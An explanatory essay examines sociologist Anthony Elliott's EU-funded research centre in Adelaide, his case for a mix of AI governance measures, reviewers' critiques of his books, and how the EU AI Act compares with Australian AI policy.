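# Anthony Elliott on AI regulation, the European Union and Australian governance

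## Elliott and the EU-funded centre in Adelaide

Anthony Elliott is an Australian sociologist at Adelaide University who studies how digital technology affects work, identity and private life. Since 2018 he has also argued publicly that governments should do more to steer artificial intelligence (AI), and he has compared Australia's efforts with those of the European Union. He runs a research centre that the EU partly funds. How much this funding matters depends on what the centre is, how much money it receives and what it has done with the money.

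Elliott studied politics and sociology at the University of Melbourne and completed a doctorate at Cambridge in 1991 under the British sociologist Anthony Giddens. *Anthony Elliott*, an author profile on The Conversation from his years at the University of South Australia, credits Giddens as the architect of "Third Way" politics. Like Giddens, Elliott writes about modernity on a large scale. In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2024), he described the digital revolution as a new phase of modernity, which he calls "algorithmic modernity", in which calculation, prediction and the turning of life into data have all intensified. He counts three of his books as a trilogy on the subject: *The Culture of AI* (2019), *Making Sense of AI* (2021) and *Algorithmic Intimacy* (2023), which is about personal relationships. He suggested that one might read *Algorithms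 of Anxiety* (2024) as an update of Jacques Ellul, the French author of *The Technological Society*.

Elliott came to AI from social theory, after writing books on the self, globalisation and travel. His degrees are in neither law nor computer science, which may be one reason his remarks on policy cover broad measures and seldom the clauses of a bill. Paris IAS's *Anthony Elliott*, the fellowship page for a writing residency in September 2026, outlines his current project, also in social theory, on what happens when people hand decisions to machines. Elliott argues that this can undermine autonomy, though it need not.

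Two of his appointments are relevant to his policy role. At the University of South Australia he became dean of external engagement, a post in the university's central administration. According to his Adelaide University staff profile, *Anthony Elliott*, he also served from 2017 to 2019 on the expert working group for the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA) report on AI, which was prepared at the request of the Commonwealth Science Council.

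### The grant and the centre

Jean Monnet was a French official and one of the founders of European integration. The EU named a grant programme after him, which is now part of Erasmus+, its education programme. It funds teaching, research and public events about the EU, and universities outside Europe can apply. One type of grant pays for a "centre of excellence", a term also used in Australia for the much larger centres that the Australian Research Council funds. Under the European Commission's *Jean Monnet Centres of Excellence*, a grant lasts three years and pays at most €100,000, and a university may hold only one at a time. In return, the centre leads research on EU subjects and shares its knowledge with policymakers, civil society and the public.

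In its programme text, the European Commission (2021) also described this kind of grant as "a vector for public diplomacy towards partner countries", one that promotes EU values and makes the Union more visible abroad. Public diplomacy is a government's effort to explain itself to the citizens of other countries rather than to their ministers.

Elliott was running an EU-funded centre before AI became its subject. The earlier centre opened in 2015 as the Hawke EU Centre for Mobilities, Migrations and Cultural Transformations, and in its first years it worked largely on asylum, refugees and travel. The focus changed in 2018, when Elliott won more than A$600,000, according to the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia, for the Hawke EU Jean Monnet Centre of Excellence (the Hawke EU Centre) and a network of researchers from six universities who would study driverless vehicles.

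If the €100,000 ceiling already applied in 2018, the Hawke EU Centre's own share was about A$160,000 at the exchange rates of the time, spread over three years. Most of the total would then have gone to the driverless-vehicle network, unless the total also includes the university's contribution. Either way, the centre was small. Its brochure, the University of South Australia's *Hawke EU Jean Monnet Centre of Excellence*, lists three people under "centre staff": Elliott, a coordinator and a senior research associate.

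The new centre had three themes: Industry 4.0, the creative industries, and migration and cultural identity, the last carried over from the earlier centre. Elliott and the sociologist Robert Holton led the theme on Industry 4.0, meaning manufacturing in which AI, robots, sensors and data networks together run much of production. In the 2022 funding round, the university won a grant to continue the centre for three more years.

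The University of South Australia has since merged with the University of Adelaide to form Adelaide University, where the centre has a successor. Elliott is again the director, and Erasmus+ and the university again provide funding. Adelaide University's *Jean Monnet Centre of Excellence for Digital Transformations* lists three subjects, all about generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content): its use in financial technology, its effect on creative work, and "Digital Regulation, Governance and Ethics".

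That third strand is the closest to the question of how Australia should govern AI. Eric Hsu and Louis Everuss carry out its research, and Elliott does not lead it. Hsu worked with Elliott on a 2016 book about global disasters and helped lead the migration theme at the Hawke EU Centre. Everuss coordinates the new centre, as he did the old one, and has written a book on how digital technologies change borders and migration. Elliott leads a separate team on the social effects of generative AI. Any proposals on regulation from the third strand will be Hsu's and Everuss's unless Elliott also signs them.

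### Lectures, videos and workshops

The Hawke EU Centre opened on 26 September 2018 with a lecture by Michael Pulch, the EU's ambassador to Australia, whom Elliott then interviewed on stage. The University of South Australia's *Hawke EU Jean Monnet Centre of Excellence Inaugural Lecture by EU Ambassador* (2018) reports that the evening covered the free-trade talks between the EU and Australia, Brexit, climate change and tension with Russia. It does not mention AI, although the centre's stated focus was the digital revolution. Later ambassadors spoke on similar topics. The university's log of events lists a delegation of European heads of mission in February 2019, the German ambassador on EU reform the next month, and the Irish ambassador on five decades of EU membership in May 2022. When the successor centre opened at Adelaide University, the current EU ambassador, Gabriele Visentin, gave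 the launch lecture, on partnership between the two continents.

Two series of online interviews extended the same work. In "Europe Now", Elliott questions European ambassadors about world problems and relations with Australia. The centre's old home page at the University of South Australia announced episode 25, with the German ambassador Beate Grzeski. "Monnet Conversations" began in May 2020 with two affiliates of the centre from European business, one Finnish and one Swedish, who discussed how companies were coping with the pandemic. In episode six, Nishant Shandilya, who represented the European researchers' service EURAXESS in Australia and New Zealand, discussed research collaboration.

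All of this is public diplomacy, and it seems competent. It gave people in Adelaide regular access to European diplomats, but calling it a programme on AI policy would be an exaggeration.

AI came up far more often when academics met each other. In mid-2021 the centre held an online workshop with a Jean Monnet centre at the University of Turin called Artificial Intelligence for European Integration. The workshop appears in the university's log under both 24 June and 24 July. Researchers from both centres looked for joint projects on the social and political effects of AI. At around the same time the sociologist of science Helga Nowotny lectured for the centre on a paradox of trust, in which people turn to AI to gain control over the future but lose some of that control because its predictions lead them to act as predicted. In September 2019 Elliott gave a public lecture in which he argued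 that the AI revolution was already well under way across the world, though unevenly. The centre also administered several Jean Monnet research projects, on robotics, digital skills and driverless vehicles.

One event for a general audience took a form other than a lecture. On 25 August 2022 the centre, the French embassy and MOD., the university's museum, held an evening called "Confluences: Digital Revolution and Everyday Life". It was part of the Night of Ideas, a French government initiative that stages talks and performances around the world. The organisers wanted people to think about AI in their daily lives. The university's description mentions no recommendations, report or vote at the end, so the evening was quite different from an organised discussion in which citizens weigh a policy before a government decides.

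Officials attended some of these events, including a 2017 summit on the future of the EU, where state and federal government employees were among the 40 people present. The Hawke EU Centre's brochure also promised briefings in Australia on European industrial policy for policymakers, business and the media. The log, which runs to 2023, has no entry under that description, though such briefings can easily take place without a public notice.

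### Elliott and the parliamentary inquiries

Advice to lawmakers is usually recorded in a numbered submission or a hearing transcript. Two parliaments that the centre could have advised held inquiries into AI while it was active, but no submission or testimony from Elliott or the centre has been found in either inquiry.

There is good evidence that Elliott took no part in the federal inquiry into the adoption of AI. The final report (Australian Senate, 2024) lists 245 submissions and the witnesses at six days of public hearings, and neither list includes Elliott, the centre or the University of South Australia. The record has a small gap, because nine submitters withheld their names and one submission is confidential. Senators were willing to hear from researchers on the social side of AI. The Australian Research Council's centre on automated decision-making and society sent a submission,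 and its director, Julian Thomas, testified. Even the Council of Learned Academies' work reached the committee without Elliott's help, when the anthropologist Genevieve Bell tabled a 2023 paper on generative AI that she and three colleagues had written for it.

Whether Elliott made a submission to the South Australian inquiry is less certain. The Parliament of South Australia's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) invited submissions by 18 August 2023 and undertook to make all of them public. When the member for Florey, Mr Brown, presented the committee's report to Parliament that November, he said it had received 46 submissions and heard 21 witnesses. He praised the Australian Institute for Machine Learning and MIT's Adelaide Living Lab among the state's research strengths and did not mention the Hawke EU Centre. But he gave no list of names, so his speech does not rule out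 a submission from Elliott.

There is now a third inquiry. In *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) welcomed the federal government's decision in August to support the opposition's proposal for the inquiry. Elliott or his colleagues may yet appear in its records.

The clearest case so far of Elliott advising government is the ACOLA working group, where he sat as an individual expert. Submissions are only one way to reach a minister, and private conversations leave few records. Still, a centre that played a large part in making AI law would probably appear somewhere in these lists.

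### Claims of influence and the question of funding

The Hawke EU Centre's brochure makes a much grander claim, that the centre is "now influencing policy-making debates all over the world". The page layout suggests that this is an endorsement by Giddens, a distinguished scholar who also supervised Elliott's doctorate. Another endorsement on the same page refers to free-trade negotiations between the EU and Australia as forthcoming, which suggests that the endorsements date from before the negotiations began in June 2018, three months before the centre's inaugural lecture. At that point, only the earlier centre, which worked on migration, had a record to praise. The brochure names no law, inquiry or government decision that the centre affected. The old home page likewise credits the centre's researchers with "influential policy papers" but gives no example of their influence. Universities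 describe most of their centres this way, and a reader can discount such claims without thinking any worse of the research.

Elliott tells Australians that the EU moved earlier on AI, and his EU-funded centre exists partly to promote relations between the EU and Australia. That connection is relevant to anyone weighing his comments on Europe. A centre like his needs its funding renewed every few years and relies on the goodwill of ambassadors for its public events, so it would be surprising if the arrangement encouraged harsh criticism of Brussels.

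None of this is evidence that he shades his views. The grants are small by the standards of research funding, and the EU is one of several backers. The Australian Research Council gave Elliott and three colleagues A$429,401 for a project on robotics and the future of work that ran from 2016 to 2020, and Japanese foundations have also supported him. His comparisons also count in his favour, because they don't single out the EU. In *How Australia can make AI work for our economy* (2019), he called for a mix of regulation, industry support and other measures, and wrote that Australia had been late compared with the EU, Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom. He has not hidden the connection either. The byline on a reposted copy of that article gives only his university, but his author profile at The Conversation lists the European Commission among his funders and mentions his directorship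 of the Hawke EU Centre in its opening lines.

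## Why Elliott thinks AI must be governed, and by what means

Elliott makes his case for governing AI across two short articles, a press release, a lecture and several books, but never sets it out step by step. He argues, roughly, that AI is already part of ordinary life, that it works differently from earlier automation, and that nobody can predict what it will do to a society. In his view, confident forecasts, whether cheerful or grim, are therefore poor guides, and governments need policies that can cope with unexpected effects.

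### From everyday machines to policy

"AI is not so much about the future as the here-and-now," Elliott wrote in 2018 with Ross Boyd, a senior research associate at the Hawke EU Centre. Their article, *The Digital Revolution*, appeared in a publication for an EU-funded forum on relations between Europe and Australia, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs republished it. It gives the everyday examples of spam filters, online maps and Amazon's recommendations. In *The Culture of AI*, Elliott adds that people rarely notice the code involved when they pay by card or walk through an airport's automatic doors. On this view, governments that are waiting for AI to arrive are already late in governing it.

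Older industrial robots mostly did one job in one place. Elliott wrote in 2019 that today's machines move about, sense their surroundings, adapt, and exchange data with other machines as they work. He does not explain why this matters for regulation, but one reason is that a fault in a fixed welding arm stays in one factory, while a bad software update can reach every vehicle in a fleet on the same afternoon. The figures he and Boyd give are weaker evidence of this change, because they show that there were more robots, not that the robots were of a new kind. Manufacturers sold nearly 250,000 industrial robots in 2015, and the industry was growing by about 10 per cent a year.

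Elliott is more careful about claims of novelty in his book than in his articles. In the book, he points out that wireless networks still depend on cables and on telegraph technology that engineers first tried in the 1830s, and he quotes the sociologist John Urry on how paper has survived in high-tech offices. If old technologies persist inside new ones, old laws on safety and privacy may also fit parts of the new ones. Elliott does not discuss this possibility in the articles.

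Elliott draws on complexity theory, the study of systems whose parts react to one another, to argue that nobody can know the effects of AI in advance. In such a system a small change can amplify itself and a trend can reverse, so the whole is hard to forecast even for someone who understands each part. He opens the book with the example of drones. In Rwanda they carry blood and vaccines to places that are dangerous to reach by road in the rainy season. The United States has used them against militants in Pakistan and Afghanistan and, according to reports he cites, has killed thousands of innocent people. French and British contractors have developed Taranis, a combat drone that can select and engage targets by itself, in a programme estimated to cost over US$2 billion. Elliott concludes that there is "no easy way in advance" of identifying how such technologies will play out. The same sentence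 appears in his article with Boyd.

The drone example supports a narrower claim than Elliott's. Nobody could have said early on whether drones would do more good than harm overall, but anyone could have expected armed drones to kill bystanders. Elliott does not distinguish between harms that anyone can foresee and other harms. Lawmakers can write rules for the foreseeable ones at once, but they need something else for the rest, such as monitoring and regular review.

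If the effects are so uncertain, sweeping forecasts deserve little trust. In 2019 Elliott wrote that the ACOLA working group had struggled with "euphoric and cataclysmic visions of AI". In *Making Sense of AI*, he describes another dispute, over how large the change is. Sceptics regard the AI revolution as hype that serves technology companies and hides more ordinary changes in work and geopolitics, while "transformationalists" believe that a new era has begun. Brzeziński (2023), reviewing two of Elliott's books, reads him as finding both camps simplistic. That seems to be Elliott's stated position, but he leans towards the transformationalists. He complains that sceptics rarely develop their criticism systematically, and he writes, as a transformationalist might, of technologies that "disrupt established economic orthodoxies".

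Elliott also argues that politics was unprepared for AI because conservatism, liberalism and socialism all developed alongside industrial society, which may be why people so often treat AI as a purely economic matter. In 2018 he and Boyd went further, wondering whether we had "simply run out of styles of thinking" for changes of this size. For them the key question was whether the EU and Australia could tolerate the uncertainty and respond to it creatively.

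None of this yet shows that governments should do more. Someone could accept every step and conclude that they should do less, because a rule that officials write in ignorance may itself do damage. To get from uncertainty to intervention, Elliott also needs the premise that some of the possible harms are too serious, or too hard to undo, to leave until they happen. He never states this premise in those words, but lists harms instead.

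### The harms he names

Elliott discusses work most often. In *The Culture of AI* (2020), a review from University College Dublin, his short answer to whether robots will destroy jobs is most likely "yes". He calls robotics "largely collar blind", meaning that it threatens office workers as well as manual ones. One of his examples is a robot that can lay 3,000 bricks a day, compared with about 500 for a construction worker. With Boyd he was more even-handed, saying that many jobs would disappear, others would improve, and AI would create many that nobody could yet describe.

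Elliott's most political remark about work is in the later book, in a passage that Brzeziński quotes. Elliott argues there that more skills and retraining are not enough, and that people need the means to "influence outcomes" about the place of work in their lives. The 2019 article, which summarises the ACOLA report, is less political and mostly covers adaptability, short courses and lifelong learning.

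Autonomous weapons appear in nearly all the texts. In both the 2019 article and the press release, Elliott names them and technological unemployment as the growing risks that Australia must weigh against the promise of AI. *The Culture of AI* includes a less obvious danger, that insurgents might tap into satellite links and camera feeds to hack military drones.

UCD quotes Elliott as writing that companies routinely buy and sell personal information without people's knowledge, and that corporate surveillance "develops unchecked". His main case is Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that harvested data from millions of Facebook profiles to influence American voters in 2016. He treats the case as typical, calling such data mining "the DNA of the platform economy". In *Book Review. Making Sense of AI*, Gubenko reports that Elliott's *Making Sense of AI* compares digital monitoring to the Panopticon,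 a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. The French philosopher Michel Foucault used the design as an image of modern power. Elliott gives less space to disinformation. In 2019 he mentioned the spread of fake news, which he said Russia and other countries had turned into a weapon.

*Making Sense of AI* (Elliott, 2021) has separate chapters on national strategies, institutions, employment, inequality and surveillance. Brzeziński describes the chapter on national strategies as a comparison of how far the United States, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates and others have put AI to use. Gubenko reports that Elliott sees a trade-off between automation and control when tasks are handed to machines. This trade-off applies directly to government, since an agency that lets software make its decisions may find it hard to regain control of them.

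The policy texts of 2018 and 2019 do not list human extinction among the harms. In *Making Sense of AI*, Elliott mentions that many people fear it but does not say he shares the fear. He also does not rank the harms he names, although they call for very different remedies, since retraining, for example, will not stop an arms race.

### The mix of measures

Elliott proposes a combination of measures as a remedy. He has published the list at least twice, first with Boyd and then alone, with slightly different wording.

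| Elliott and Boyd, 2018 | Elliott, 2019 |
|---|---|
| global governance | governance |
| local regulatory mechanisms | regulation |
| civil society participation | civil society participation |
| industry support | industry support |
| business compliance | business compliance |
| digital understanding "throughout populations" | digital literacy "throughout Australian communities" |

The 2018 version roughly divides the work between international bodies and local regulators. The 2019 version drops the words "global" and "local" and doesn't explain how governance differs from regulation. (Governance is usually the wider term and includes standards, codes of conduct and organisations' supervision of themselves, whereas regulation means rules with legal force.) This change probably reflects a different audience more than a shift in Elliott's views. The 2018 article was for readers in Europe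 and Australia, while the 2019 article was about Australia alone, and in it Elliott still wanted an international framework for ethical AI. But the 2019 list fits the danger of autonomous weapons less well, because no country can deal with that danger alone.

"Digital understanding" also became "digital literacy". The second phrase sounds more like a skill a college can teach and certify, and elsewhere in the 2019 article Elliott suggests small qualifications for basic digital literacy in AI.

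Two statements from the day the ACOLA report was launched pose a larger puzzle. In a University of South Australia press release (2019), Elliott said that "we have to be much more interventionist" and craft policy to cope with unexpected shifts from the digital revolution. In the article, he wrote that "we have to be much more agile" and that policies should help us cope with the same shifts. The passages are so alike that one looks like a rewrite of the other.

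A regulator could be both "interventionist" and "agile" if it had wide powers and revised its rules often. In practice the two aims often conflict, because binding law takes years to pass and businesses value it partly for its stability. In policy debates, "agile" often means few fixed rules and plenty of guidance, which is close to the opposite of intervention. Elliott most likely wants governments to step in early and revise often, but he mentions no mechanism for doing so, such as a law that expires unless parliament renews it. A press officer or an editor may also have chosen one of the words, so readers shouldn't make too much of the contrast.

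### An illustration: robots in the supermarket

In the press release, Elliott cites supermarket robots that audit shelves as an example of AI already in use. He does not discuss how to govern them, so the following illustration is not his. Suppose a supermarket chain buys robots that photograph the shelves and report empty spaces and wrong prices. The robots also photograph customers and do some of the work that night staff used to do.

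Every measure on the list would help. Governance would settle who in the chain and in government is responsible for the robots, and which technical standards the robots should meet. Parliament could use regulation to require the robots to stop when a child runs in front of them and to limit how long the chain may keep pictures of shoppers. Civil society participation would bring in the shop workers' union, privacy groups and perhaps an organisation for blind people, who might find a silent machine in the aisle alarming. With industry support, a small grocer could afford the same equipment as the big chain. Business compliance would be the daily work of testing the machines, training staff and recording accidents. A customer with some digital literacy would know that the robot has a camera and might ask where the pictures go.

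So far the list does well, and it includes several points that someone thinking only about regulation would have missed. But its measures can conflict. If the government offers the chain a grant to buy robots while the union asks for a delay, industry support conflicts with participation, and Elliott doesn't say which should take priority. Nor does he say when a robot needs special rules. One that only counts tins may need none, unlike one that recognises faces. "Business compliance" assumes that a rule exists and that someone checks it, but he doesn't specify who, and it could be a privacy regulator, a workplace safety inspector or a new body. Elliott asks for the "right" mix of measures without explaining how to identify it.

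### "Democracy After AI"

Two years later Elliott took up the problem of who would act, though in much more general terms, in a talk he gave by video link to a festival of public debate in Turin on 8 October 2021. The festival's programme, Biennale Democrazia's *Un pianeta, molti mondi* (2021), lists the talk under an Italian title that means "Democracy and everyday life in the age of artificial intelligence". The page for the University of South Australia's *Jean Monnet Lecture Series*, which includes a summary, lists it as "Democracy After AI".

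Elliott suggested that private life may be growing more private, in the sense that people are left alone with their worries, although many believe that AI has ended privacy by letting companies and governments monitor whatever anyone does online. Democracy depends on people coming to see private troubles as public issues. A woman who cannot find work may blame herself until she learns that thousands of others are in the same position, and then unemployment becomes a political question. The American sociologist C. Wright Mills built his idea of the "sociological imagination" on this step, and Brzeziński sees the same aim in Elliott's books. Elliott argued that with AI, the exchange between private and public has become detached from politics. Much of it now happens out of sight, in government surveillance programmes and in businesses that profit from personal data. To take an example that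 is not his, a job applicant rejected by a screening program has no way to find the others it rejected for the same reason.

He added that representative institutions are increasingly powerless in the face of digital change. He cited the Polish sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, for whom the haunting political mystery was no longer what to do but "who would do it, if we knew". Elliott took this to mean that people know well how little freedom they have to act.

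Cambridge Analytica, Elliott's own example from *The Culture of AI*, counts against his first claim, because a private worry clearly did become a public issue. Millions of people learned what had happened to their data, and in 2018 the US Senate questioned Facebook's chief executive about it. The case somewhat supports his claim about weak institutions, because Congress had passed no general privacy law in response by the time he spoke in Turin.

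Elliott ended the lecture hopefully. He said that AI mixes people and intelligent machines in new kinds of identity politics, and that the main result is a "radical reconfiguration of the politics of life itself" more than a surveillance apparatus directed against the individual. He added that there was still everything to play for, a phrase he also used to close the 2019 article. This works as encouragement, but it does not answer Bauman's question, because Elliott names nobody who would do the work.

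The lecture also fits poorly with the list of measures. In 2019 Elliott wrote as though governments could assemble the right mix of measures once they saw the need. But if representative institutions are losing the power to act, somebody has to repair them first. Treating civil society participation and digital literacy as the repair would reconcile the two, since both might help people discover that they share a problem. Elliott may well have had this in mind, though the summary of the lecture does not make the link.

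### A diagnosis or a programme?

In Elliott's defence, he is a sociologist describing a change in society, and such a description isn't expected to specify penalties. Brzeziński makes this case best, using Bauman's distinction between legislators and interpreters. A "legislator" is an intellectual who designs a well-ordered world and works with those in power to build it, while an "interpreter" helps people make sense of a confusing one and prepares the ground for debate. Brzeziński counts Elliott among the most distinguished interpreters of the age of algorithms. In her review of *The Culture of AI* (2020), Rachel McLay similarly reads the book as a wake-up call to social scientists, in which the outcome depends on human choices and thoughtful public engagement is essential.

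This answers the objection for the books, but less well for the 2019 article. Elliott published the article on the same day as a report written to guide government decisions, and he told readers what Australia needed "now". A short article has no room for draft clauses, but Elliott could still have said which measure matters most, and a sociologist is well placed to judge that. His own remark about work suggests that participation should come near the top. If people need real influence over the place of work in their lives, the supermarket's night staff should have a say before the chain signs the contract.

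Reviewers disagree about how much the books add beyond the diagnosis. Gubenko credits *Making Sense of AI* with placing the technology in the wide context of human activity and calls it an interesting attempt at a many-sided account. But she finds that much of it "simply paraphrases existing accounts", so that reading it often feels like watching one TED talk after another with Elliott as the moderator, though she thinks he probably intended this. She also regrets how little he writes about education, which is a surprising gap given that his remedies include digital literacy. Brzeziński is much more positive and finds description and criticism well balanced. But by his account, too, the chapters on inequality and surveillance lead up to a call for dialogue about new strategies rather than to the strategies themselves. McLay thinks the earlier book makes few claims about what kind of change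 AI is bringing, and that experienced researchers may get less from it than students.

The sharpest objection for policy is to a later book, *Algorithms of Anxiety*. Smithies (2025), in *The Power and Powerlessness of Component Analysis*, calls it important and even brave but objects to its unrelieved gloom. He suspects that critics like Elliott mistake one component, the algorithm, for a whole infrastructure of software, networks, data warehouses and chips, which he thinks creates a sense of powerlessness. Citing the media scholar Wendy Chun, he argues that people have a better chance of improving and regulating algorithms if they see them as things that humans designed at a particular time. The charge of overlooking infrastructure does not fit *The Culture of AI*, where Elliott discusses cables, satellites and databases at length. The point about powerlessness is harder to dismiss, because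 a programme that relies on public participation needs readers who think taking part is worthwhile.

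## Europe as a comparison for Australia

Elliott's policy texts date from 2018 and 2019 and mention Europe only briefly. In them, Elliott claimed that Europe, among others, had started earlier than Australia. He was not recommending the EU AI Act, which the European Commission did not propose until April 2021.

### What he said about European policy

In the 2018 article that the Australian Institute of International Affairs republished, Elliott and Boyd credited the EU with policies designed to capture the benefits of digital change and offset its risks "for all EU citizens". They named the Digital Agenda for Europe, which dealt with matters such as fast broadband and digital skills, and the Digital Single Market strategy, which dealt with barriers to online trade between member states. Neither was mainly about AI. They wrote that Australia was taking "significant steps to follow suit", with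 an innovation roadmap to 2030 and a forthcoming Digital Economy Strategy.

Elliott and Boyd praised what the strategies were meant to do but gave no evidence of whether they worked. They also treated the strategies largely as ways to promote AI. Most of the national figures in the article are for spending, such as US$1.8 billion over five years in France and US$209 billion by 2030 in China. They did not mention the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, although it had begun to apply six months earlier and was by far the best-known European rule on digital business.

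A year later Elliott was less generous to Australia, in the article that ranked it behind the EU, the United States and others. In a University of South Australia press release from the same week, he complained more narrowly that most advanced countries had already completed government-sponsored reviews of AI. He said Britain's House of Lords committee on AI had "really set the bench-mark" for the analysis governments need.

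The one model Elliott singled out was an inquiry into the economic, ethical and social implications of AI by a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British parliament. The committee published its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, on 16 April 2018 (Horizon CDT, 2018). *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble*, a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, highlights the advice that Britain should become "a pioneer in ethical AI" and that there should be a code of ethics for all sectors. The committee advised against a general law on AI, the kind the EU later passed, because it thought such a law premature and preferred to rely on each sector's existing regulators.

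His list of forerunners is also mixed, since the United States and the EU were heading in different directions. The main American step of 2019 was an executive order from President Trump that stressed competitiveness and lighter regulation. Ranking the United States and the EU together ahead of Australia can therefore only measure how early a government paid attention. Even on timing, the gap was perhaps smaller than Elliott implied. An undated policy brief on Futurium, a European Commission website for policy discussion, describes Australia and the EU as both "taking the first steps" towards ethical AI.

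### Three EU-funded projects

Research could have provided a better comparison. Besides the centre itself, the EU funded three Jean Monnet projects led by Elliott, all intended to examine European policy from outside Europe.

The first was about robotics. The University of South Australia (2017) announced the grant in August 2017. According to the university's *Erasmus+ Jean Monnet Project*, the team wanted to know how people perceive EU policy and investment in robotics and AI, and what these mean for workplaces, retraining and digital skills. To find out, it brought academics from Europe and Australasia together with businesses, policymakers and community groups. Meetings followed in Munich in May 2018, in Warsaw and Helsinki a year later, and in Adelaide in July 2019, the week before the launch of the ACOLA report.

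The Munich workshop, which the city's technical university ran with one Danish and one other German university, was about how to rethink digital skills to promote growth and keep society together (University of South Australia, 2018). The project's description already called government intervention "increasingly vital", so the workshops were unlikely to test whether it was needed. The question about perceptions also has no clear answer. The University of South Australia's combined list of publications from all its Jean Monnet grants, which runs to 2023, includes two articles by Boyd and Holton on AI, work and society, but no title about how anyone perceives EU policy on robotics.

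The second project, on Industry 4.0, dealt most directly with what Australia could learn. University of South Australia (2019) reported that it was one of 251 successful applications out of 1,315 that year, and the only Australian one. Elliott's partners came from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, Nürtingen-Geislingen University in Germany and the Jagiellonian University in Poland. According to the University of South Australia's *Erasmus+ Jean Monnet Project*, the EU had set up "digital innovation hubs" where small manufacturers could learn about new technology, get advice and find investors, and the project team thought Australian officials and firms could benefit from talking to Europeans who were further along.

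Australia could borrow these hubs without passing any law on AI. In the terms of Elliott's mix of measures, they are industry support.

The team planned a workshop in Munich to compare Germany with Poland, another in Helsinki on future jobs and social rights, and briefings in Australia. It also promised a booklet, a case study and a scholarly publication. The university's list has no title on Industry 4.0 or European industrial policy, perhaps partly because the pandemic began a few months into the two-year grant.

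The network on self-driving vehicles ran from September 2018 to December 2022, according to Mobility Lab, University of Tartu's *CCAMEU*, and linked universities in Australia, Germany, Denmark, Estonia, Japan and New Zealand. The University of South Australia's *Erasmus+ Jean Monnet Network* describes three groups of researchers, working on transport systems, on cities, and on how people in Europe and elsewhere see the EU's leadership in the field. The method was largely qualitative. Roskilde University's *Jean Monnet Network* outlines a plan to combine a view of whole transport systems with studies of everyday experience.

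According to ASSA's *Professor Anthony Elliott wins prestigious European Union grants*, the 2018 notice of the award, the network's researchers were to make policy recommendations and evaluate "3rd country transfers" of EU policy, in which a country outside the EU borrows a European measure. That evaluation would have tested the comparison Elliott draws. The closing account, Mobility Lab, University of Tartu's *Erasmus+ Jean Monnet Network Action on automated mobilities*, covers workshops in five cities but mentions no such evaluation. It describes discussions with carmakers about ethics and risk, a debate in Copenhagen on whether "smart" cities are also pleasant to live in, and a meeting in Dublin on how the pandemic had changed travel. It ends largely with questions for future research.

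One publication linked to the network, *What is Smart for the Future City?* (Freudendal-Pedersen, Kesselring and Servou, 2019), does have findings about policy. The authors examined how people in Munich argue for automated driving, using seven interviews with planners, politicians and business people, twelve official documents and two websites. They found four recurring storylines, about efficiency, innovation, competitiveness and technology. "Efficiency" could mean smoother traffic, less parking or cleaner energy, depending on the speaker, which helped very different groups agree. Carmakers tested vehicles around the city without involving the local authorities. The authors thought that much of the talk about innovation simply kept the private car at the centre of planning.

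This is a useful warning for any government that is told a technology is inevitable. However, the study is small and preliminary, covers one region, and does not claim to represent even Germany. It was submitted in November 2018, two months after the network began, and most of its material came from doctoral research already under way. Elliott is not an author, and the study does not analyse Australia.

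Although the promised study of borrowed policies has not appeared, the projects did have a route into Australian policy, most clearly through the researchers involved. The university's list shows that several of Elliott's European partners, including Kesselring, Servou and Freudendal-Pedersen, wrote submissions on transport for the ACOLA report, which was meant for Australian ministers. Researchers at his own centre wrote on employment and identity.

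### The EU AI Act

There is no known article, submission or interview in which Elliott discusses the EU AI Act. *Making Sense of AI*, which has a chapter on national strategies, came out in the same year as the Commission's first draft of the Act. He may have discussed the Act in a lecture or a later book, but what he wrote in 2019 is not a sound basis for citing him for or against it.

The Act does address when a machine needs special rules, a question his mix of measures leaves open. Roberto Viola (2024), in *Building trust in artificial intelligence*, compares the Act to a pyramid. Most uses, such as music recommendations, are at the bottom and face few or no duties. High-risk uses are above them and include AI in recruitment, education and products already covered by safety law. Suppliers of these systems must use adequate training data, manage risks, make human oversight possible and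 check that the system conforms to the rules before they sell it. The EU bans the uses at the top, such as "social scoring", in which an authority rates people by their behaviour.

A supermarket robot that counts tins would be near the bottom of this pyramid, but software that decides which staff to hire would be high-risk, even if it ran on the same computer.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules because people can use them for many different purposes. Every provider must document its model and give information about the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

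The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The Commission gained its main powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

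The high-risk duties are less settled. Most were due to start on the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Even on the original timetable, they would have applied for only four months by December 2026. Australia can study the text of these rules but has almost no record of how they work.

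### Should Australia follow?

Viola runs the Commission department that drafted the Act, and he wrote for an Australian readership a few weeks after negotiators agreed on it. He offered five lessons: make sure systems are safe before anyone uses them, regulate uses rather than the technology, match the rules to the risk, enforce them without undue burden, and make developers answer for harm. His case for the second is the most persuasive. A rule about hiring decisions still makes sense when the software changes, so it avoids the risk that a rule about a particular technique will be out of date before it takes effect.

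The EU has not followed all of this advice. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to the technology itself, however it is used. In 2024 it adopted a new directive on liability for defective products that covers software, but in 2025 the Commission withdrew a companion proposal on liability for harm from AI. Viola's lessons are sensible, and Australia could accept most of them without copying any of the Act's articles.

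Kai Zenner, who took part in the negotiations as an adviser to a German member of the European Parliament, gave Australians more cautious advice. In Capital Brief's *The lessons Australia must learn from the EU's sweeping AI curbs*, he recommends using existing law where possible. He says the EU "failed a little bit" because it got carried away by the idea that everything about AI was new and did not check what 116 other laws already covered. He visited Canberra a week after the Australian government had proposed mandatory guardrails, while the choice between existing and new law was still open.

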